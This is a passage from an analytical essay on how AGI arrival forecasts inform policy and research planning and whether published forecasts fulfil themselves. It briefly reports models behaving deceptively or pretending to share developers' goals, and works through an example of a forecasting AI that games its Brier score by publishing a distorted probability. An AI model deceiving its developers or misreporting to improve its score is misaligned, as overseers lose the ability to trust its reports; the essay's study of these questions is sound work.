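Brundage later came to a similar view. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he still thought many policies were worth pursuing whatever the exact date. But he said in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had changed his mind about forecasting, because most policymakers won't act unless they think a situation is urgent. He compared AI to pandemics, which governments had been warned about many times before COVID. He also worried that policy might still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

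By December, Brundage was using an early date to rule out whole types of work. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he called it almost certain that companies would build AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He told readers to help in the next few months instead of planning to have an impact several years later. He wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

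This use of a forecast is bigger and riskier than creating urgency. A three-year project that someone abandoned on his advice would have finished at the end of 2027. Even on Metaculus's current forecast, which is earlier than most surveys, that would probably have left a few years to use the results.

### Planning around the median

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, objected in 2025 to people abandoning slower projects. She had seen people give up work that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out to be worse. They seemed to believe their work would matter only if they finished it before their median date for AGI.

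An example shows the problem with that. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2028, 2030 or 2040, so the median is 2030, and that safety work does no good after AGI arrives. A slow safety project produces 10 units of value a year from the start of 2028. A fast one produces 10 units a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030.

| | AGI at end of 2028 | AGI at end of 2030 | AGI at end of 2040 | Average |
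|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow project | 10 | 30 | 130 | 57 |
| Fast project | 20 | 40 | 40 | 33 |

Someone who plans only for the median year will compare 30 with 40 and choose the fast project, even though the slow one is worth far more on average. If the other two dates are equally likely, the slow project is worth more on average whenever the chance of the 2040 date is above 10%, so it hardly matters whether that chance is 30% or 40%.

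Elmore argued more broadly that a strong plan should not depend on small changes in the forecast. If every new AI model makes someone rethink their strategy, they should probably have planned for better models from the start. She accepted that a good estimate can help people plan their own work and do outreach, but thought that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close. She preferred an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, which she considered a good idea on almost any forecast.

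The example supports her point about small changes, but not ignoring dates altogether. The slow project is the better choice because AGI might arrive late, and someone who put the chance of that at 5% would be right to drop the project. Her point supports using the whole distribution of possible arrival dates, as Toby Ord recommends.

It is also debatable whether a pause makes sense regardless of when AGI arrives. If AGI is three years away and dangerous, a pause could prevent a disaster. If it is forty years away, an indefinite pause starting now might deprive people of decades of useful technology while the danger was still far off. Elmore could reply that current systems are already dangerous enough and close to being AGI. That may be right, but it is a view about how near the danger is, which forecasters dispute.

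### People who do use dates

Many of the people who replied to Brundage said that dates affected their decisions. In the comments on his essay, one AI safety researcher described what he or she would do with different amounts of time:

| Time until AGI | What the researcher would work on |
|---|---|
| 5 years | Scaling up the most promising current methods, despite their flaws |
| 10 years | New ideas that others could scale up later |
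| 20 years | Clarifying the problems, mentoring people and building up the field |

This researcher guessed that between a quarter and a half of people in AI safety would find better dates similarly useful. On this account, the proportional change in the time left matters, rather than the number of years added. Going from five years to ten doubles the time available and changes the work completely, while going from 20 to 25 adds only a quarter and changes little. Dates also affect what kind of AI to prepare for. If AGI comes within ten years, developers will probably build it with today's methods, but over fifty years they may invent something quite different, which makes more theoretical research attractive.

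Others mentioned careers. A degree or a long rise through the civil service takes years to become useful, so it looks like a worse choice if AGI is near, while technical research can be useful sooner. One commenter reported saying "it all depends on AI timelines" about once a week, in conversations about careers or bringing more people into the field. Recruiters should concentrate on finding people who can do technical safety research if AGI will arrive early, but they can put more effort into building up policy work if it will arrive later.

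The effect of the date is easiest to calculate for grants. If a project only helps when AGI arrives within ten years, its expected value doubles when the chance of that doubles, and a funder should be willing to pay up to twice as much for it. A technology that takes 30 years to have any effect loses more than half its importance for someone whose median date is 20 years away, because by that forecast AGI will more likely than not arrive first. One commenter suggested that a foundation might spend billions on AI research or chip production on this basis. Brundage agreed that this was a prominent exception to his argument, though he thought such spending might make sense even if AGI were expected later.

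Another commenter was even more sceptical than Brundage and thought nearly all research on AGI dates had been a poor use of time. In this commenter's view, it was worth knowing whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1% or more than 10%, but whether it was one-third or two-thirds mattered much less. Somebody else asked about the difference between a median of 2050 and one of 2027, which is harder to dismiss. In 2022 those dates were 28 and 5 years away, so on the researcher's ratio test they differed by a factor of more than five.

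All of this shows that people consult dates, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions as a result. Brundage had said he would change his mind if he saw several historical cases in which people sensibly changed their plans because of forecasting research. The replies mostly described how people would choose under different dates, and none gave a case in which a forecast had led to a choice that later proved right.

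### RAND's division of policies

Governments face the same choice as the foundation, with more options and more people affected. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are worth having whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only for some arrival dates.

Sarma and colleagues' robust group includes technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking their progress and forums for international coordination. An agency that can test AI systems will be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, even if it comes from an entirely new method. But imposing strict safety requirements in the near term means assuming that AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs means assuming that it isn't. They don't reject policies that depend on a date, but they want governments to state the assumption and decide in advance when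 to review it.

Advocates often claim that their proposals belong in the robust group. Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, for example, cites the *AI 2027* scenario but argues that the United States must address AI's risks now whether superintelligence takes one year or ten. That is reasonable for dangers that already exist, such as chatbots that give people instructions for chemical weapons. But ten years allows far more time than one to pass a law or build a secure data centre, so the claim can't cover every measure.

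Sarma and colleagues also match different areas of policy to different kinds of evidence:

| Area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system demonstrates a dangerous capability | A system that can help design a pathogen is a danger before it goes on sale |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously | These take years to pay off, and stopping and starting is expensive |
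| Jobs and wages | When economic effects appear | Governments can measure lost jobs, wages and productivity |

Support for research seems less neutral than it appears in the table. Sarma and colleagues treat American leadership in AI as good whenever AGI arrives. Someone who thinks a race to build AGI is dangerous would regard more funding for AI research as a mistake if AGI is near and a good investment if it is far off. The report acknowledges that two officials can accept the same forecast and want different things, and this seems to be an example.

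### Whether it is safer to prepare too early

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI even if it is unlikely, because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues compare the two outcomes. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, the early preparation will still have produced useful testing equipment and trained staff.

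However, money spent preparing for AGI can't be spent on present problems. Badly designed rules could favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage people from sharing AI models openly and prevent useful research. Nobody can count inventions that never happened, so the harm from such rules is easy to underestimate. Taken far enough, the argument for preparing can also justify almost any amount of spending, because one can always point to a small chance of catastrophe.

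The disagreement is easier to see with symbols. Let $p$ be the chance of early AGI, $r$ the harm that preparation would prevent if AGI came early, $c$ the cost of preparing, and $d$ the extra harm that preparation would do if AGI came late. Preparing is worthwhile if

$$p \times r > c + (1-p) \times d.$$

With some invented numbers:

| Situation | $r$ | $c$ | $d$ | Prepare if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
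| Preparation works well and does no harm | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Same, but it would prevent a catastrophe | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.05% |
| Preparation works less well and does harm if AGI is late | 30 | 5 | 10 | 37.5% |

The top row requires little forecasting, since few people would put the chance of early AGI below 5%. The second row shows that a large enough catastrophe makes the forecast irrelevant. The forecast matters a great deal in the last row, because current estimates range from well below to well above 37.5%.

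Testing laboratories probably belong near the top of this table and strict early regulation nearer the bottom. So the argument for preparing early is good for some preparations and weak for others. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend actions that do reasonably well across many possible futures. On security, though, they recommend planning for the earlier plausible dates, because an unexpected dangerous capability would do much more harm than buying testing equipment too soon.

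They compare this to how military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The planners can do this because they already think such a crisis is plausible and serious, and they have a large budget. An agency that can afford to prepare for only two of ten possible emergencies still has to judge which are more likely, even if it never assigns them percentages.

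### Waiting for a trigger

Another way to plan is to set a trigger, an observable event chosen in advance that starts a response or a review. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop one version of this idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that any AI model with that capability would need. If a model gains the capability before the safeguards are ready, the developer has to delay.

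His main example is an AI that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do this, its developer may release it only if a determined person can't extract the advice from the released version. The developer must also store the model securely enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

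People with very different dates in mind can agree to a rule that requires safeguards once AI reaches a given capability. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the safeguards next year too, while someone who thinks it is decades away will expect the rule to require little more than regular testing in the meantime. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies like this by 2024, but the policies were voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own as its systems get close to the capability.

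It is hard to recognise when a model has reached the trigger. The ideal experiment would give novices an AI model and basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no AI. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers might use a harmless substitute or study how much a human expert helps novices over a chat service. Most tests are much simpler, such as asking the model questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may still be unable to guide anyone through the real task. Testers can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it if it has memorised the answers.

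Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers should start responses automatically. AI has passed professional exams, exhausted benchmarks that researchers meant to last for years, and gained users extremely quickly, but none of these events changed policy dramatically. They think people find it hard to choose thresholds in advance, argue about their significance once AI reaches them, and can't know beforehand what the right response will be.

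By contrast, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses similar history to argue that companies should pause AI development now. It supposes that somebody had promised in 2020 to pause if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close. But the writer chose these triggers already knowing what had happened, so it is unclear whether anyone would have picked them in 2020.

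Neither example tests whether a commitment made in advance would work. No government had promised to act when an AI passed the bar exam, so it isn't surprising that none did. The history does show that governments don't respond to milestones without a prior commitment, which could equally be a reason to make such commitments binding.

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing plans. For example, they say governments should reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far off once an AI system can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Even this trigger needs a more precise definition. If "several weeks" means 80 hours of work and the METR trends from the last section continue, AI would reach the trigger between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027 if it has to succeed half the time, or between late 2027 and late 2028 if it has to succeed four times out of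 five.

### When preparation takes longer than the warning

A trigger is only useful if there is time to respond after it. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in those years AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses", his phrase for a very large number of AI systems, all more capable than the best people. He heads an AI company and so has an interest in people believing this, but the slowness of legislation isn't in dispute.

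Suppose that some preparation takes four years and must be ready when AI can complete year-long software projects with a 50% success rate. On the trends in the last section, that happens between July 2028 and December 2029, so the work should have started between July 2024 and December 2025. That means starting when AI could manage tasks of about half an hour on the faster trend, or about 11 hours on the slower one. By March 2026, METR had measured task lengths of at least 16 hours, so anyone who starts now will finish late on both trends.

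To choose a trigger, a planner therefore has to forecast how long it will take to get from the trigger to the danger, and compare this with how long the preparation takes. This is usually easier than forecasting AGI's date, because the period is shorter and people can correct the forecast as they watch progress. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer also allows for such estimates. A company that expects to reach a trigger in a certain number of years can work out when to hire security staff, and can leave a margin by acting when tests suggest the capability is near.

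Before ChatGPT, people who expected AI to match humans within 10 or 20 years used the same reasoning. Helen Toner (2025) recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that they wanted work to begin immediately because safety research, international agreements and better security might take decades. Their opponents saw no sign of such AI within 30 years and preferred to focus on present problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks this was a sensible debate. But she says that most views have since converged on about three to twenty years, and that even the late end of that range justifies starting now.

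That convergence is less general than it sounds. A commenter on Toner's post said that when someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes". The surveys discussed earlier also include plenty of later dates. But Toner's argument holds as long as AGI within twenty years is a serious possibility. If preparations take twenty years, the time to begin is the same whether the median forecast is 2030 or 2045. The date does affect which preparations are worth starting, since some will be too slow if the early one is right.

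The robust options may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders predict, many of the measures they recommend won't be ready. Unemployment insurance and retraining schemes, for instance, take years to legislate and set up, so governments that wait for mass unemployment before starting will leave people without help when they most need it.

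This changes the foundation's decision. The testing team was worth 60 either way, but suppose it needs five years to become useful and would be worth only 30 if AGI came early. Its expected value is then $60 - 30p$. It beats B only when $p$ is above 50%, and A only when $p$ is below about 36%, so it is no longer the best choice at any probability. The foundation must again choose between A and B, and the better choice depends on whether $p$ is above or below 40%.

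One remedy is to prepare faster. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies should develop safeguards the way they develop products, releasing early versions and improving them, because waiting for a finished version may take too long. A rough testing team that starts work in six months will miss things that a better one would catch. But if it restores most of the team's value in the case where AGI arrives early, the foundation can fund it without deciding whether the probability of early arrival is above or below 40%.

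## How a published forecast can change the outcome

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, argued that predictions about human affairs can affect the outcome, whereas predictions about Halley's comet don't change its orbit. In his story, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound and could pay out much of its money at short notice. Then people hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent.

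A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, starts out false and changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it true. For example, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can make depositors withdraw their money until the bank fails. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof of having been right all along. Merton also mentions the "suicidal prophecy", or self-defeating forecast, where people's reaction stops the prediction from coming true.

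On this definition, an early AGI forecast is self-fulfilling only if it would have been wrong had nobody published it. If AGI were going to arrive in 2030 anyway, a published date of 2030 would be accurate but not self-fulfilling. The complaint that forecasts fulfil themselves also conflicts with the claim that AGI is inevitable. If someone will build AGI whatever people choose, a forecast may change when it arrives but can't change whether it arrives. Critics who say forecasts could bring AGI about must think people could decide not to build it, which fits AI Now's objection to talk of inevitability.

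### Allowing for the reaction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to them, as Perdomo recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Two papers disputed this in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and the other by Grunberg and Modigliani, *The Predictability of Social Events*, on market prices. Both argued that a forecaster can allow for the reaction and publish a number that will be right once people have reacted.

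Let $F$ be the published wait for AGI in years and $T$ the actual wait. Suppose early forecasts attract money and talent, so that

$$T = 10 + 0.5F.$$

Publishing 10 years produces a wait of 15. To find a forecast that comes true, set $T$ equal to $F$, which gives 20. Now suppose that early forecasts alarm governments into slowing development:

$$T = 30 - 0.5F.$$

Publishing 10 years now produces a wait of 25, so the warning delays the event. The only forecast that comes true is again 20.

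| Published wait | Actual wait if early forecasts speed AGI up | Actual wait if early forecasts slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 10 years | 15 | 25 |
| 20 years | 20 | 20 |
| 40 years | 30 | 10 |

The table also shows how influential forecasts can make a forecaster's track record misleading. Suppose everyone expects AGI to take 40 years until a forecaster publishes an estimate of 10. If forecasts of early arrival speed AGI up, it would have taken 30 years without her forecast and takes 15 with it. She appears to be off by 5 years, although she would have been off by 20 if she hadn't published. If such forecasts slow AGI down, it would have taken 10 years without her forecast and takes 25 with it. She looks like an alarmist, although her estimate would have been exactly right if she hadn't published it.

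### When a correct forecast exists

Both equations have a solution for a general reason. Suppose every possible wait lies between 0 and 100 years, and small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result. If the forecaster publishes 0, the actual wait can't be shorter, and if she publishes 100, it can't be longer. So for at least one forecast from 0 to 100, $T$ must equal $F$. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to many quantities at once. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls the two conditions boundedness and continuity. Together they guarantee that a correct public forecast exists, though one may exist without them.

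There may be no forecast of the number of years until AGI that stays correct once it is published. If nobody ever builds AGI, there is no number of years to forecast, though a forecaster can avoid this problem by giving the probability of AGI by a certain year, which always lies between 0 and 1. There may also be no correct forecast if people react suddenly, so that a small change in the forecast causes a large change in the outcome. Suppose a parliament imposes a long ban whenever the published wait is under 15 years and otherwise does nothing, and that AGI takes 30 years with the ban and 10 without it. Any forecast under 15 years then leads to a wait of 30 years, and any other forecast leads to a wait of 10, so no forecast is correct. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the same structure, in which a forecaster who keeps correcting the last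 mistake alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

The problem is milder for a real forecaster, who wouldn't know the parliament's exact threshold. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 years, publishing a forecast of about 17 years gives a one-in-three chance of a ban and an average wait of about 17 years. Her forecast matches the average, although AGI will actually take either 10 or 30 years.

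*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 results refute the claim that public forecasts always defeat themselves, but they don't guarantee that a correct forecast exists in every setting.

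Even where a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how people will react. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far they will believe the forecast. Take the first equation again and suppose people only half believe what they read, so that they plan around the average of the published wait and the 40 years they assumed before. The equation becomes

$$T = 10 + 0.5\left(\frac{F+40}{2}\right) = 20 + 0.25F,$$

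and the correct forecast moves from 20 years to almost 27. AGI forecasters don't know these numbers, and nothing in the 1954 proofs tells them how to find them.

### How strong the effect would have to be

Both equations have the form $T = a + bF$, where $b$ is how many years the actual date moves when the forecast moves by one year. For Halley's comet, $b$ is zero. If $b$ is negative, forecasting an earlier date delays the event. A forecast fulfils itself completely only if $T = F$ for any $F$, which requires $b = 1$ and $a = 0$. AGI would then arrive in 5 years if forecasters said 5, and in 50 if they said 50.

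Critics who say that forecasts of early arrival hasten AGI are right if $b$ is positive, however small. If the published wait falls from 30 years to 10, AGI comes one year sooner when $b$ is 0.05 and ten years sooner when it is 0.5. The stronger claim, that forecasters create the date they announce, requires a $b$ close to 1. No one seems to have estimated $b$ for AGI or established whether it is positive. Because $b$ describes the combined effect of everything forecasters publish, one more estimate among dozens would have a much smaller effect.

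A critic might reply that what matters is whether AGI arrives at all. For that question a bank run is a better model than a straight line. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a certain bank. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

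$$q = p - 1.5(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

If the AI publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run on the bank will match it, so the AI could honestly publish any of the three. If it publishes 50%, the chance becomes 47.6%, and if it keeps correcting its forecast, the forecast will fall to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the chance becomes 71.8%, and repeated corrections will raise the forecast to 90%.

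If belief in AGI worked like this, a small difference in published forecasts could decide whether anyone built it. But a tipping point also requires a strong reaction. Near 60%, each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the real probability by about 1.2 points. A critic who thinks AGI is close to such a tipping point has to explain why investors and engineers would overreact that much.

Palacio-Vera's model suggests where to look for overreaction. It separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, such as drivers who avoid a road because they expect everybody else to use it. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even if nobody could have predicted the event in private. AI companies that speed up because they expect their rivals to speed up resemble trackers.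 A government that intervenes only when it expects companies to race ahead is more like a hermit. The overall effect of a forecast would depend on the mix of trackers and hermits, which the model doesn't specify.

### Revising the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues study whether a forecast that affects its own subject ever stabilizes if forecasters keep updating it. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new defaults and changes its interest rates, which affects defaults again.

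Their condition for it to settle is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much outcomes move when the forecast moves. $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the penalty's slope can change. With squared error, the basis of the Brier score, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition holds when outcomes move less than the forecast does. In the AGI equations, this means $b$ must lie between −1 and 1.

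Suppose a forecaster publishes a wait of $F$ years, and people's reaction makes the actual wait $T = 30 - 0.5F$. If she starts at 10 and replaces each forecast with the wait it would produce, she gets 25, then 17.5, 21.25 and 19.4, approaching the correct forecast of 20. With a stronger reaction, $T = 50 - 1.5F$, the correct forecast is still 20, but the same method moves her away from it. Starting at 18, only two years off, she gets 23, then 15.5, 26.75 and 9.9, each further from 20 than the last.

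The bank can watch thousands of loans, but AGI forecasters have no earlier arrivals to learn from. This also limits how far a more recent result applies to them. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that an algorithm can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast abruptly changes how people react. But the algorithm learns from repeated outcomes, and it sometimes chooses its forecast at random. Survey researchers do publish new AGI dates every year or two, and respondents may count rising investment as a reason for an earlier date. If previous forecasts caused some of that investment, respondents are partly reacting to the effects of their own earlier answers.

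### Why an honest forecast may not score best

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast stable if the forecaster has no reason to change it after seeing the results it produced. They call it optimal if it has the lowest average error once its own influence is taken into account, and achieving this can require the forecaster to publish a deliberately inaccurate forecast.

The formula for the average Brier score, $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, shows why. A forecaster normally can't reduce the second term, but if her forecast affects $q$, she can reduce it by making the event more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same sums work for a question such as whether AGI will exist by 2040. Suppose the true probability is 70% if she publishes 50%, and rises by one point for every five points she adds:

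| Published probability | True probability after publication | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 76.6% | 0.183 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.186 |

The forecaster's honest forecast is 75%, but she gets a better score by publishing 83%. The exaggeration makes her forecast slightly less accurate, but it also makes the outcome more predictable.

The bank-run example is more alarming, because an AI that optimized only its Brier score would ruin the bank. An honest forecast of 10% has an average Brier score of 0.09. Publishing 100% raises the true probability of a run to 94.6% and has an average score of 0.054, the lowest, and so the best, on the curve.

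A comment on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that the same trade-off could explain human overconfidence, since confidence sometimes helps people succeed. This explanation may apply to the heads of AI companies, who can announce a date and spend money trying to meet it.

Oesterheld and colleagues looked for a scoring rule under which forecasters would score best by being honest. For questions with two possible outcomes, they found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously, so a human expert might stand to win millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. No scoring rule can guarantee near-perfect honesty when there are three or more outcomes, as there are when a forecast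 spreads its probability over many possible years.

They also simulated about 950 random cases with five possible outcomes and compared the best-scoring forecast with the true probabilities. The average error was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The simulation used simple, invented reactions to the forecast, so it doesn't show how large the distortion would be for AGI.

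One remedy is to have many forecasters, each with little influence. In one model of a prediction market, prices end up close to an honest forecast when every trader is small. This favours a crowd over a single famous forecaster. On Metaculus, for example, one of 1,900 users can hardly move the published median. Honest forecasts can still be useless. In the extreme case where publishing a probability makes it the true one, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but no better than a coin-flip, while one who says 0% or 100% is right every time. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that forecasts can be calibrated in this way and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

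### Moore's law as an industry plan

Moore's law is probably the best-documented case of a technology forecast that influenced its own outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Sarma and colleagues describe how this observation became a shared plan. By the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association was using it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which companies, investors and governments used to plan their research. In 1996 Moore said of such a trend that "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it did not keep up with the curve.

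A timetable that everyone believes makes investment less risky in the chip industry. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and factories, often from different companies, and each company takes a risk if it invests before the others are ready.

But the timetable couldn't make a smaller transistor work. If transistors had stopped working below some size, companies would have spent their money and all missed the target. A limit like this adds a minimum wait to the equations. If AGI can't arrive in less than 15 years however hard people try, then $T = 10 + 0.5F$ holds only for forecasts of 10 years or more. Publishing a forecast of 5 years would still produce a wait of 15, not 12.5. A forecast can speed up work that benefits from more money and better coordination, but it can't provide an idea that researchers still lack.

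It is also unclear how much of the improvement in chips the roadmaps caused. Moore was well placed to judge, but his remark is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and there was no second chip industry, working without a roadmap, to compare with. Manufacturers would have competed to make better chips even without roadmaps.

An AGI date is a poorer target than Moore's law. Chip makers could count components and see within a couple of years whether they were on schedule, while AI companies don't agree on what would count as AGI. METR's time horizon looks more like Moore's law, because it is a number that doubles at short intervals. An AI company could decide that it must double its models' time horizon every four months to keep up with its rivals, and the trend would then continue partly because the company was aiming for it.

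### The routes from a date to the outcome

Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and make regulation seem urgent, all of which may speed up AI development. They say pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent, which may slow it down. They don't measure any of these effects, and the direction of two of them is doubtful. Urgent regulation seems more likely to slow AI companies than to speed them up, and complacent governments would leave companies freer to move fast.

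| Route | What an early date might do | Likely effect on AGI's arrival | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Persuade investors to pay for chips, data centres and training | Earlier | Spending rose as forecasts moved earlier, but either could have caused the other |
| Recruitment | Attract engineers to AI companies, or people to safety work and campaigning | Earlier for engineers, unclear for the others | People's accounts of their own career plans |
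| Rivalry between companies or states | Make each side hurry for fear of the other | Earlier | Moore's remark about chip makers, with no measurement for AGI |
| Regulation | Persuade governments to restrict development sooner | Later, if the rules bind | No measured effect |
| Deliberate slowing | Persuade companies or states to limit their own pace | Later | Some company leaders called for this in 2026, with no measured effect on the date |

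It is possible to get a rough idea of the size of the investment route. If early forecasts permanently raised companies' computing power for training by half, and it kept growing about fivefold a year, companies would reach any given level sooner by

$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 5} \approx 0.25\text{ years},$$

or about three months. Even a tenfold increase would save only about 17 months. On these figures, forecasts that merely add to existing budgets have little effect on the date.

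The effect would be far larger if computing power keeps growing this fast only because investors believe AGI will arrive early. A thousandfold increase takes about four years if computing power grows fivefold a year, but about twenty if it only doubles every two years. If investors would fund only the slower growth without forecasts of early AGI, those forecasts could bring AGI forward by more than fifteen years, assuming that computing power is the main constraint on reaching it. The dispute is therefore about why investors are paying. Rapidly growing AI revenue gives them a reason unrelated to when AGI arrives, though it may not justify all the spending.

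The closest parallel to rivalry over AGI is Merton's example of two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself for defence, the other takes this as a threat, and the preparations help to cause the war. Merton thought people could break this circle only by giving up the belief that started it, and he doubted that telling them it was false would be enough. With AGI, the belief may be partly true, because a company that thinks its rivals are hurrying is often right. It would also have a reason to hurry even if nobody published a forecast.

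Merton had a way to test whether a belief had caused the facts that seemed to support it. White trade unionists in America excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work employers offered during strikes. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. A similar test for AGI would need companies or countries that had not seen the forecasts, but all the important ones have seen them.

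Regulation and deliberate slowing could outweigh a lot of extra investment. Suppose a forecast of early arrival raises computing power by half, bringing AGI forward by three months, but also frightens governments into a six-month halt. The net effect is a three-month delay. If companies keep buying chips and developing ideas during the halt, they might make up some of the lost time, and AGI could still arrive earlier than it would have without the forecast.

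## Whether date forecasts make AGI seem inevitable

Critics worry most that published dates can convince voters, investors or governments that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. People who believe this have little reason to campaign or legislate against it. Critics give different accounts of how forecasts spread this belief and who gains from it.

### How the critics think it works

The AI Now Institute objects that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon solve humanity's hardest problems, almost any harm or expense in building it seems justified. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. The institute takes him to mean that we should build more data centres and let AGI deal with the climate. It sees the same reasoning in the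 idea that the US government must be taken apart and rebuilt because superintelligent AI may be close.

The climate argument depends on AGI arriving soon, because if it is sixty years away, the data centres could add to emissions for decades before AGI is any help. A credible late forecast would therefore reopen the debate that an early one makes easier to end. AI Now itself uses evidence to reopen the debate, citing a survey in which 84% of responding AI researchers considered the neural networks behind today's large models insufficient for AGI. If nobody published forecasts, Schmidt could still claim that AGI was near, and his opponents would have less evidence to answer him with.

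AI Now also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars of public money on general advances in AI, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed by its own standards. This supports the claim that grand promises attract public money, but it also shows that the money may not produce what was promised.

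*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the promise of AGI has lasted because it is vague and far enough ahead that nobody can check it. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype", as opposed to ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints. Promoters can present AGI as close enough to justify investing now and leaving companies alone, but distant enough that they don't have to answer for missed dates.

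His evidence consists of statements by industry leaders. In September 2024, for example, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is the middle of 2038, so the phrase sounds precise but commits him to very little. But a Metaculus forecast has written criteria and a probability for each year, so the theory fits executives' remarks much better than it fits date forecasts. An honest forecaster with a wide probability distribution, such as Kokotajlo, can also sound as if AGI were both near and far.

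Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that the dates often shift with funding cycles and competition between companies. This is plausible and would be easy to test by comparing the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds, but he doesn't test it. He also mistakenly places the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause after Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony, although the letter came out eight weeks earlier.

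The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the problem is power. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she says that an executive who predicts his product will be the most important in history is trying to sell it, and that people who believe him buy it and help make the prediction true. She thinks most predictions contain "veiled orders", and that believing them uncritically amounts to obeying in advance. She recommends asking who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who benefits if people believe it.

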